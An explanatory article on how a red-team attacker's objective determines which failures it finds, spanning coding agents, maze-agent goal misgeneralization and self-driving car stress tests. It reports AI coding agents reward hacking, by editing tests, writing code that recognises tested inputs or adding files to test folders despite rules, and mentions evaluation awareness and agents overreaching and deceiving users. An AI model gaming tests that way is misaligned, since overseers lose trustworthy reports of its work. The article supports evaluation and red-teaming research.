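# How the adversary's objective determines which failures red-teaming uncovers

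## Three things an attacker can be told to look for

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Software security borrowed the idea, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now red-team their models before and after release. The attacker may be a person, a program that mutates text or a second AI model. The attacker objective is what the attacker is told to look for, and it strongly influences which failures turn up.

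Three objectives recur in the research. An attacker with a degradation objective looks for situations in which the system does its task badly or not at all. An attacker with a harm objective tries to get the system to produce an output or action from a list of harmful ones. An attacker with a lure objective builds a situation that rewards pursuing a goal other than the intended one, and watches whether the system pursues it. A system can do well against one of these attackers and badly against another.

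### A search with four parts

Whoever the attacker is, red-teaming is a search with four parts: the situations the attacker may create, the target system that acts in them, a judge that decides whether the outcome counts as a failure, and a search score that determines which attempts the attacker keeps and develops. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes much the same arrangement for aircraft and self-driving cars. An adversary disturbs the environment, a simulator works out what the vehicle does, and a formal safety property separates acceptable runs from failures. One such property is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

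A judge of that kind returns only yes or no, which gives a search little guidance. If near-collisions are rare, thousands of random attempts return "no" and the attacker cannot tell which to build on. Engineers therefore add a cost function, such as the smallest distance between the two aircraft during the run, and the search keeps whatever reduces it. This distance is the search score, but the safety property is still the judge of whether a run counts as a failure.

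With language models, the score and the judge's verdict diverge more easily, since no physical distance measures how close a reply came to being harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge that gives the final verdict from the scorer an attacker may use while building attacks, and both from the criterion people care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks company policy. The judge only approximates that ruling, often poorly.

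*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier studies of automated red-teaming never state which behaviours the attacker is meant to elicit. A reader has to infer them from the judge, typically a content-safety classifier, a model that flags offensive, sexual or criminal text. An attacker that learns from such a classifier may produce nothing but profanity, even though the classifier can detect much else. If profanity already earns full reward, finding other kinds of failure earns the attacker nothing more.

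### The objectives in simple notation

In the definitions, x is a situation the attacker creates and τ is the run that follows, meaning everything the target system outputs and does in x. The same x can produce different runs because these systems behave partly at random, so the definitions use averages (E) and probabilities (P).

Under the degradation objective, the attacker chooses x to minimize E[R(τ)], where R(τ) is the task return, which measures how well the system did its job. This rewards the attacker for setting impossible tasks. A refinement called regret avoids that by comparing the return with the best one achievable in the same situation.

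For the harm objective, let J(τ) equal 1 if the judge finds a listed harm in the run and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses x to maximise P[J(τ) = 1], which does not include the task return. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) likewise scores the safety of a run separately from the quality of the work. It studies teams of AI agents in which an attacker takes over some of the members and tries to minimise the safety score alone. The team designer's objective includes quality, but only in runs without an attack. An attack that ruined the work and harmed nobody would therefore not change either side's objective.

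For the lure objective, let W(x) be the system's possible gain, minus effort, from doing the work as intended, and S(x) the same for a shortcut. The attacker chooses situations in which S(x) is greater than W(x), then records G(τ) = 1 if the system takes the shortcut. The situation x contains no request for the shortcut. Researchers who train game-playing agents call the unintended goal a proxy goal, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines game levels where the proxy goal and the true goal lead to different behaviour.

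### One coding agent, three attackers

A coding agent is a language model with permission to read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose a company gives such an agent an hour to repair an invoicing program that fails one of its automated tests. The program's folder also contains its logs, a settings file with a database password, and the test file. The fault is a rounding error, which a competent agent can find within the hour.

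The degradation attacker plants misleading log entries that make a slow database look like the cause of the error. The agent spends the hour on the database, finds nothing wrong and gives up. The test records a return of 0, where an undisturbed run would have earned 1. It does not record whether the agent could not find the error or stopped trying, and nobody has checked what else the agent did during the run.

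The harm attacker leaves the logs alone, poses as a colleague and asks the agent to expose the password. The judge searches the agent's output for the password. If the agent refuses, the test records no failure, even if the agent then abandons the repair. The test also doesn't record harms that aren't on the list.

The lure attacker leaves the test file editable, without misleading the agent or asking it to cheat. Finding the rounding error takes most of the hour, but changing the number the test expects takes seconds and also makes the test pass. The judge checks whether the test file has changed. If it hasn't, the judge can't tell why. The agent may have no inclination to cheat, may not have noticed the opening, or may have recognised that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

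Four possible endings to the hour, put to each judge in turn, come out like this:

| What the agent does | Degradation judge: does the test still fail? | Harm judge: is the password in the output? | Lure judge: did the test file change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the rounding error | No failure | No failure | No failure |
| Follows the false trail and gives up | Failure | No failure | No failure |
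| Reveals the password, then repairs the error | No failure | Failure | No failure |
| Edits the test so that it passes | No failure | No failure | Failure |

An agent that fakes a passing test result gets full marks from the degradation judge, so a search that keeps low-scoring runs discards that run. A more careful judge would catch the fake by running an untouched copy of the test, but an engineer who adds that step has already anticipated that an agent might be tempted to fake the result.

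In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built a lure of this sort from two established sets of coding tasks. They altered tests to contradict the written specification, told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and kept the test files editable. A program that follows the specification cannot pass such a test, so every pass is a cheat and the judge has almost nothing to decide. The invoicing example is harder to judge because an honest repair also passes. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, cheated on 76% of tasks in one set drawn from large software projects, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with the same kind of alteration.

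The models also cheated in different ways. In one of the project-based sets, Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests, in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 often left the test file unchanged and wrote code that recognised the tested inputs or made every comparison return true. A judge that only checked the test file for changes would have missed much of GPT-5's cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other methods, such as looking up the published fix online. In one case, an agent acknowledged a rule against modifying the tests but then wrote a new file into the test directory.

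This kind of cheating is called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for a model in training that settles on an unintended solution because it brings a high reward. Current models still do it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six frontier models, telling agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. In the first round, when agents had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. How often a lure works therefore depends heavily on the situation the attacker builds, which a single figure for a model's "tendency to cheat" doesn't show.

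### Misuse and misalignment, ability and inclination

If the coding agent reveals the password to a false colleague, that is misuse, because a person with bad intentions has used the agent to do harm. Rewriting the test is misalignment, since nobody asked for it and it goes against the intentions of the people the agent works for. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, covers both. It measures how people could misuse AI, how well safeguards hold, and how agents behave while working for users.

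Misalignment also occurs outside the laboratory. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. An attacker who only imitates malicious users would be unlikely to find such cases. But objectives don't correspond exactly to kinds of failure. A harm list can include "edits a protected file", and a harm judge will then record the edit whether it resulted from misuse or misalignment.

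A second distinction is between ability (what a system can do when it tries) and inclination (what it does when it has several options). Zhong and colleagues varied inclination while ability stayed the same. They gave models four versions of the instructions, ranging from a loose one ("pass all tests") to a strict one that told the model to stop and report a flawed test. The wording made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original tasks, but on the impossible tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. An evaluator who measured only performance on the original tasks would have missed this effect.

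Confusing the two can also make a system look more capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and warns that a model may appear to demonstrate an ability when it has instead exploited the task. A high task return is therefore not evidence of skill or good conduct until someone checks how the system achieved it.

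### What a success rate counts

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases in which the judge records a failure. Choosing cases instead of attempts can change the rate enormously. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a new attack had a success rate of 0.89 and an established attack had a rate of 0.31 on the same model. The established attack got one response per harmful request, while the new one got 392, from which a scorer picked the most promising for the judge. If a single response is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful response in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, that chance is 0.98, so a request the model refuses 99 times in 100 would almost certainly be counted as a success for the attack.

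They also tried simply repeating each unmodified request 50 times at a setting that makes responses more random. On one model this reached 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the best specialised attack in an earlier study, which used a different judge.

Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026 shows the same effect. Participants broke the models' safeguards in only 2.8% of attempts, but that amounted to 157,308 breaks, and 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about a quarter, achieved at least one.

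Judges also introduce errors. If the true failure rate is α, and the judge catches a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless runs, the expected reported rate is tα + f(1 − α). With α at 1%, t at 90% and f at 5%, the expected reported rate is about 6%, and most of the reported failures are false alarms. Missed failures can also bring the reported rate down to zero. Padmakumar and colleagues found goals on which every attacker they tried, trained or untrained, scored zero. They traced this to the step in their own procedure that wrote the attacker's instructions, which had altered the goal so much that the attacker was no longer pursuing what the detector looked for.

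A low failure rate, even a well-measured one, applies only to the objective that was tested. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra gave in to 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% of attempts to get help with biological weapons, and it cheated in 0.8% of ordinary agent tasks. For Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7%, 6.2% and 8.0%. Cheating was the lowest of the three rates for OpenAI's model and the highest for Google's, so neither model's weapons rates would have shown whether its cheating rate was higher or lower. The rates also measure different things, since the weapons rates are the chance of a break within one attempt and the cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios.

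Coverage is the share of all failures, or of all kinds of failure, that a search finds. A high success rate does not imply high coverage. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) notes that a high rate can mask a lack of variety among the successful attacks. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) make coverage a condition of the search. They fix six threat categories and measure the fraction in which at least one attempt scores above a threshold, so fifty variants of one trick cover only one category. The measure is useful, but somebody has to write the list of categories, and overlooking a kind of failure that isn't on the list doesn't lower the score.

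The same limit applies to a search that finds nothing. A system that fails in 1% of runs has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 independent runs without failing. Corso and colleagues give a more cautious general bound, which requires about 18,400 clean runs to reach the same 5%. Both calculations assume that the runs come from the situations the evaluator cares about. For example, ten thousand clean runs of the coding agent with a write-protected test file give no estimate of how often it would edit the file if it could.

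## Theory: what each objective is bound to find or miss

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a coding agent can fail, so the share that a search has found can't be measured directly. In a small mathematical model such a list exists, and one can prove which failures an attacker will reach. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues develop a model of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They study whether an agent can learn the wrong goal when an adversary chooses the situations it trains in. A red-teamer also chooses situations, but for an agent that no longer changes, and much of the argument still applies.

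### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

The running example is a simulated mouse in a maze, which earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, where a mouse that has learned to go to the corner behaves just like one that has learned to go to the cheese. If the cheese is moved, the corner-seeking mouse still navigates the maze well but goes to the wrong place. This failure is called goal misgeneralization.

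A policy, written π, is the rule that determines what the agent does at each moment. V(π, x) is the return that policy π earns on average in situation x. It adds up the rewards along the run and counts later rewards slightly less, so a shorter path to the cheese earns more. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, is then:

G(π, x) = max V(π′, x) − V(π, x), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

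The proxy goal here is a second reward function that rewards the mouse for reaching the corner. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Examples are a maze with the cheese in the corner and a maze in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, since every policy in the second maze earns zero on the intended goal and is therefore optimal for it. A situation is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal achieves a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. This formal definition requires a possible loss of intended return. In a looser sense, a situation distinguishes two goals when they lead to different behaviour, even if the difference doesn't reduce that return.

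### Two theorems

Suppose a share α of training situations and a larger share β of deployment situations are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose it produces a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

The first theorem concerns this ordinary kind of training. If α is no larger than ε, training might produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal after deployment but falls more than βC short of the best return there.

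The proof constructs a policy with low training loss and high deployment loss. The policy pursues the proxy goal in every situation, and in C-distinguishing situations it does so in a way that loses more than C. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing situations. In the others it can lose at most 1, and they make up only a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. After deployment it loses more than C in a share β of situations. With α and ε both at 1%, β at 90% and C at 0.8, its average loss is at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 after deployment.

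The theorem shows that such a policy can get through training, but whether training will produce one depends on what is easy for the agent to learn. The same arithmetic applies to any test that reports an average. On a benchmark where the cheese has moved in 1% of the mazes, a corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1% of the points, and an evaluator would probably attribute the loss to clumsiness.

The second theorem replaces the fixed mix of situations with an adversary that chooses the mix giving the agent the highest regret. Training aims to minimize this worst-case regret. Every policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best return after deployment.

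This proof shows that the agent's regret after deployment is at most ε. The mix of situations after deployment is one the adversary could have chosen, so the agent's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. Its worst-case regret is at most ε above the lowest that any policy can achieve. That lowest value is zero, because in this model the policy can see which situation it is in, so a single policy can do the best thing in each.

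The result doesn't depend on the share α, because the adversary can put all its weight on mazes with moved cheese, however rare they are. If the adversary only ever gets within η of the highest regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse. A policy that comes within ε of the best return under every possible mix of situations must nearly minimise worst-case regret, so the regret criterion excludes no policy with this kind of robustness.

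"Every possible mix" means every mix of the situations in the model. An adversary that can rearrange the walls but not move the cheese gives no protection against a corner-seeking mouse. The theorem assumes the adversary can build the distinguishing situations, though nobody has to tell it which ones they are or what the proxy goal is.

Red-teamers don't retrain the agent, so only part of this applies to them. If a finished agent's regret is at most ε in every situation, its average regret in use is also at most ε. And if a proxy goal causes regret above C in some situation, a perfect regret search will return a situation at least that bad, though not necessarily the same one. For example, a mouse that also gets lost in very long mazes could have its highest regret there, and the search would then find the poor navigation and miss the wrong goal. In training, the adversary moves on to the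 next weakness once the mouse has learned long mazes. A red-teamer who stops at the single worst case would miss that next weakness, so red-teamers have good reason to keep many high-regret situations.

### Hopeless situations

The raw degradation objective leaves out the comparison with the best policy, so the adversary looks only for the situation in which the agent earns least. An appendix to the same paper shows that this objective can leave the wrong goal in place.

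Let m be the best return any policy can achieve in the worst situation the adversary can choose. No policy's worst-case return can exceed m, so any policy that earns at least m in every situation is optimal against the return minimiser. If the adversary can seal the cheese behind walls, m is 0, and a mouse that never touches the cheese in any maze is optimal. The general theorem is that some policy that is optimal against the return minimiser earns, in every situation after deployment, only the smallest achievable return that is at least m. The paper's grid-world experiments are consistent with this.

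The two attackers can rank situations differently because the best achievable return varies between situations. If it were the same everywhere, regret would be that constant minus the agent's return, and both attackers would produce the same ranking. A degradation search is therefore much safer when it is limited to tasks that people have already solved to the same standard than when it may invent its own.

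The argument for regret predates its application to goals. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues wanted a program to generate hard but solvable mazes for training. An adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's return built mazes with unreachable goals. Rewarding it for regret instead favored solvable mazes, since a maze that nobody can solve has no regret. They connected this choice to mid-twentieth-century decision theory, in which Abraham Wald had proposed judging a decision by its worst outcome and Leonard Savage had proposed judging it by its worst regret.

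Two of their payoff tables show why the choice matters. In one, policy A earns 0 in both of two situations, while policy B earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Worst return favours A, although both policies fail in the second situation. Worst regret strongly favours B, whose highest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A. In the other table, a cautious policy earns 75 in each of five situations. Five other policies each earn 100 in four situations and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different situation. Average return favours these five, which average 80. Worst regret favours the cautious policy, whose highest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

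Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the gap in returns between success and failure is wider than the range of returns within either, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimising worst-case regret then always selects such a policy. Their result concerns competence, while the later theorems use the same criterion to distinguish a competent agent with the right goal from one with the wrong goal.

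### Five mazes

We can compare the three attackers using an invented example in which the agent is a mouse that secretly prefers the corner to the cheese. For simplicity, its return is the share of runs in which it gets the cheese, however long that takes.

| Maze | Best return | Agent's return | Regret | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary maze, cheese in the corner | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | None |
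| B: sealed maze, cheese out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| C: cheese moved away from the corner | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | None |
| D: shortest path breaks a vase that the reward ignores | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| E: agent visits the corner first, at no cost | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

An attacker that minimises return picks maze B, which has the lowest return, 0. This reveals nothing about the mouse, because the maze is sealed and even a mouse devoted to cheese would earn 0 there. Without maze B, the same attacker would pick C, which is the right answer.

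An attacker that maximises regret picks C, where a capable mouse could always have reached the cheese but this one reached it only by chance. The harm attacker picks D, where the mouse breaks the vase. That is a real failure, and the regret attacker misses it completely, but it has nothing to do with the corner, because any mouse that takes the shortest path would break the vase.

A lure author who suspects that the mouse likes corners would build mazes that put the corner and the cheese in different places, and watch where the mouse goes. This exposes the goal in C and also in E, where the mouse visits the corner and then collects the cheese as intended. Return, regret and harm are all perfect in E, but the maze is still informative, since a mouse that goes out of its way for the corner when this has no downside may also do so when it has one. The paper calls such situations "possibly" distinguishing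 because another corner-seeking mouse might have stayed in the corner and lost everything.

If the author had suspected a preference for dark squares instead, the lure would have found nothing in either maze, unless the corner happened to be dark.

### A trusted reward and a known best return

The regret attacker misses maze D because the reward ignores the vase. It would also miss the coding agent's faked test result if the reward were based on the test passing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing situations, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. This assumption is the weakest point in applying their result to red-teaming, because distinguishing situations are rare in training and designers have had little chance to check the reward in them.

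Even with a correct reward, regret doesn't measure harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that distance from the best outcome can't distinguish a disappointing result from a damaging one. Suppose that not deploying the agent would give a return of 0. In one situation, the best possible return is 1 and the agent earns 0.1, so its regret is 0.9 even though it did a little good. In another, the best possible return is 0.2 and the agent earns −0.3, so its regret is only 0.5, but people would have been better off without it. A search for high regret would select the first situation over the second.

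They propose measuring from two other points. The first is the baseline value, which is what would happen with no agent at all. Anything below it is detrimental, but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. They therefore add a second point, the "orthogonal value", which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A result V is then catastrophic to degree η if V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value). In their grid example the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a return of 3.9 or less would be catastrophic to degree one half. An attacker could search for results far below the baseline without a list of harms, but it would still need a reward that accounts for damage such as the broken vase.

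An evaluator also needs to know the best achievable return, which is usually unknown outside small mazes. Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent that works in the same maze. Their adversary's score is the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average. In a sealed maze, both agents fail and the score is zero. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the second agent performs. If that agent also runs to the corner, maze C scores close to zero and the search misses it.

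Estimates that take less computation have done worse. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that the approximations then in use tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training in situations they had already mastered. They proposed scoring each situation by its "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate there. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that it equals the variance of the return for tasks with only two outcomes.

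That makes sense for training, since an agent learns most from tasks it can sometimes do, but it would be a poor search score for red-teaming. In the table, the mouse succeeds 90% of the time in maze A and 10% of the time in maze C, and both mazes score 0.09, although the regret in C is nine times higher. If the mouse never reached the cheese in C, the maze would score 0, the same as the sealed one. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general criticism that learnability gives a score of zero to situations that the agent always fails but that a better agent could handle.

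Another common estimate takes the best return the agent has ever achieved in a situation and subtracts its expected return. This works well for maze C once the mouse has stumbled on the cheese, which has about a 65% chance of happening within ten runs. Until then, the maze looks impossible. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) shows that such estimates overlook the hardest situations, for instance the few mazes where the agent must fetch a key to open a locked door on the only path. The paper's replacement estimate finds more of these, but it can also overrate impossible mazes. The paper therefore sets the score of any maze the agent has never solved to zero. As a result, a maze that is merely very hard for this agent gets the same score as an impossible one.

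Red-teamers can restrict the search to tasks with a known solution, which is easier for them than for people who generate millions of training mazes. An engineer who has already repaired the invoicing program knows that the best return is 1, so a consistent failure by the agent counts in full. However, the search then can't cover tasks that nobody has solved.

The second theorem assumed the policy could see which situation it was in. When it can't, some regret may be impossible to remove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal at opposite ends. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn −1. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0, while a policy that knew the maze would get 1, which leaves a regret of 1 that can't be removed. Ordinary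 mazes in the same example give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps returning to the T-mazes, even if the agent is failing ordinary mazes that it could learn to solve.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to this case by adding a term for the gap in unavoidable regret between the adversary's worst mix and the situations after deployment. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes, the gap here is 1, which exceeds the reward available in those mazes, so the guarantee becomes empty. As a remedy, Beukman and colleagues propose holding the agent's behaviour constant in the situations with the highest regret, setting those situations aside and searching again among the rest. A red-teamer can do something similar by hand. If the agent fails an invoicing task because nobody wrote down which rounding rule the company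 uses, the red-teamer should record the missing rule, remove the task and continue the search.

### A list of harms, a guess about the goal

To use a harm objective, an evaluator doesn't need to know the best return or have a reward for the task. This is a considerable advantage, but the evaluator does need a list of harms. If "breaks a vase" isn't on the list, all five mazes score zero and the scores can't guide the attacker's search.

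Even a complete list of harms wouldn't expose the mouse's goal. A search that scores only harm can't distinguish two policies that have the same probability of causing a listed harm in every situation, and neither a corner-seeking mouse nor a cheese-seeking one harms anybody in mazes A, B, C and E. The search will detect a wrong goal only where pursuing it causes a listed harm. That may be enough for someone deciding whether a particular agent is safe to release into known surroundings, who may care only about D, but someone who expects the surroundings to change has more reason to worry about C.

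A lure can reveal the goal before it causes any loss, but its designer has to guess what the goal might be, perhaps from the agent's training history. Regret has a clear advantage here because it registers the loss of the cheese whatever the mouse was pursuing.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to fetch an object of a particular colour and shape. Most were then trained in a second stage with a second object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times each. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that the agents had not encountered before.

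The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that they were never trained to choose between two objects. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features, so reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences.

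This suggests that the author of a lure could start with whatever stood out most in the training situations and whatever earlier training stages rewarded. Brown and Young also fit a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training stages alone. These are small agents in small mazes, so we shouldn't expect a language model's goals to be as easy to predict from its training. The study also tried every pair of objects on its list, which took 27,600 runs for each agent. That is possible only when the list is short, and this one didn't include a preference for the top left corner.

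## Simulators: changing only the attacker's reward

In a simulator, researchers can keep the target system and its surroundings the same, change the attacker's reward and run the search again. Any consistent difference in the failures then comes from the reward. Researchers can also count the failures exactly, because the simulator records every position at every step. Engineers who test self-driving cars ran such experiments several years before red-teaming language models became common.

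### A car at a crosswalk

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely way a system could fail. Engineers first applied it to aircraft collision avoidance, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars. In the paper's simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while one or two pedestrians cross. At each step the attacker chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how large the errors in the car's sensors are. The car's simple driving program keeps its distance from the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignores anyone still at the roadside. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the program isn't safe, which made it suitable for demonstrating the method.

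Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used a similar crosswalk and changed the reward. The original reward subtracts M at each step, where M measures how unusual the attacker's action is compared with normal pedestrian and sensor behaviour. Any collision, whoever caused it, ends the run with no further penalty. If the run ends without one, the attacker loses 10,000 plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between car and pedestrian. The large penalty makes finding a collision the attacker's main goal, the distance guides early attempts, and M favours plausible collisions.

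Their first change was to count a collision only if the car had driven improperly beforehand. They judged this using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules for assigning blame for accidents. Under these rules, the minimum safe distance depends on speeds, reaction times and braking power. Once the car is too close to somebody both lengthwise and sideways, it must respond in a prescribed way, for example by braking at or above a certain rate. A collision counts only when f, the share of steps in which the car breaks these rules, exceeds a threshold. In runs without a qualifying collision, f also replaces distance as the attacker's guide.

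Corso and colleagues trained one attacker on each reward in a simulation with a single pedestrian, then drew 1,000 action sequences from each attacker. Under the original reward, most collisions were not the car's fault. In a typical one, the car slows down correctly and the pedestrian walks into its side. Under the modified reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors keep the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

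The result for the modified reward is partly built in, since it rewarded nothing else. The result for the original reward is more informative, because the attacker seldom returned crashes that were the car's fault even though they existed in this simulator. A pedestrian walking into a stopped car is like cheese sealed behind walls, because no driver could do better. The driving rules stand in for a competent driver, which provides some of the benefit of regret without computing the best possible outcome. They are an imperfect substitute, since a car can obey every rule and still miss a swerve that would have prevented the crash.

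Their other change was to reward variety. The reward for a collision increased with the average distance between matching segments of its paths and those in the best failures already saved. For this test they used two cars and two pedestrians, and counted any approach closer than half a metre as a failure. Both searches ran for the same number of iterations and could return up to 25 failures.

| Kind of failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilar failures |
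|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian too close, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car and pedestrian too close, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Two cars too close | 0 | 6 |

Both searches returned the full 25 failures, so an evaluator who only counted failures would rate them equal. But all 25 from the original search were of one kind, in which a pedestrian moves towards a car that has already stopped. The search rewarded for variety found two more kinds, both of which may point to faults in the driving program. Its reward did not account for blame, however, and the pedestrian was still at fault in 15 of its 25 failures. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work. The counts come from one simple driving program, so the direction of the effect deserves more trust than its size.

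### What vehicle testers did next

Later researchers ran into both problems again with more realistic driving software. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) observe that many testing methods still treat all collisions as equally valuable, so a trained attacker learns to cause crashes by driving recklessly, which they call reward hacking. Their attacker drives a second car on a simulated highway. It receives a bonus of 30 for a valid collision, one in which it left the other car enough room to react before it changed lanes or braked. For an invalid collision, it receives a penalty that grows with how far the gap fell short of that distance.

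With a second step that varies the cars' starting positions and speeds, this method found 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the second step adds extra search. Humeniuk and colleagues also grouped about 200 distinct failures of each driving program into roughly 12 patterns, which gives a better idea of coverage than the number of failures.

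*Teach-to-Crash* (September 2026) uses a cruder test of blame. It classes a collision as avoidable if, at any moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The stopping distance is v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres, where v is the speed and a is a braking rate of 6.5 m/s². For the crosswalk car, travelling at 25 miles per hour, this is about 11 metres. The formula includes no reaction time, and the paper treats an avoidable collision as only weak evidence of a correctable fault.

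*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a general account of the method, includes a "differential" version that compares two systems, looking for situations in which one fails and the other doesn't. The attacker gets the usual reward for the first system's failure and, as *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) explains, the same reward with its sign reversed for the second's. A crash that neither system could avoid therefore brings little reward. The results also omit faults that both systems share, as with Dennis and colleagues' second maze agent.

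The distance score itself is a separate cause of the lack of variety. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, examined AV-Fuzzer, an established program that generates new traffic scenarios from those in which vehicles came closest to each other. Over 100 consecutive steps, nearly all the collisions it found were of one type. The highest-scoring near-misses all resembled each other, and the scenarios generated from them displaced others that were dangerous in a different way but not yet close to a crash.

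Chen and colleagues split the search into two stages. The first counts conflicts, meaning places that two vehicles will reach within a short time of each other. Only the second uses distance, to turn conflicts into crashes. In tests on Baidu's Apollo driving software, limited to straight roads, their method found up to 12 types of collision, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer and 10 for another program, MOSAT. They also changed how the search alters scenarios, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new score alone.

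A search guided by a distance-based score sometimes finds more collisions than one guided by another objective. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares distance with forecasts of when the driving system will misbehave. In one setting, the forecast-guided search produced 57 collisions from 174 risky moments, while the distance-guided search produced 19 from 181. Elsewhere in the comparison, distance produced slightly more collisions in total but needed many more test runs.

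### Three mazes with a known best return

Vehicle testers have to use rules of thumb to judge whether a failure was avoidable, but in a small maze a program can compute the best possible return exactly, so the adversary can be rewarded directly for regret. The theorems on regret assumed an ideal adversary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also reports how real adversaries performed in three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid.

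The first is the maze with the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese normally lies on a dish, and a mouse that has learned to look for dishes goes wrong when the cheese is somewhere else. In the third, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training mazes usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good habit. The distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time it could spend opening chests.

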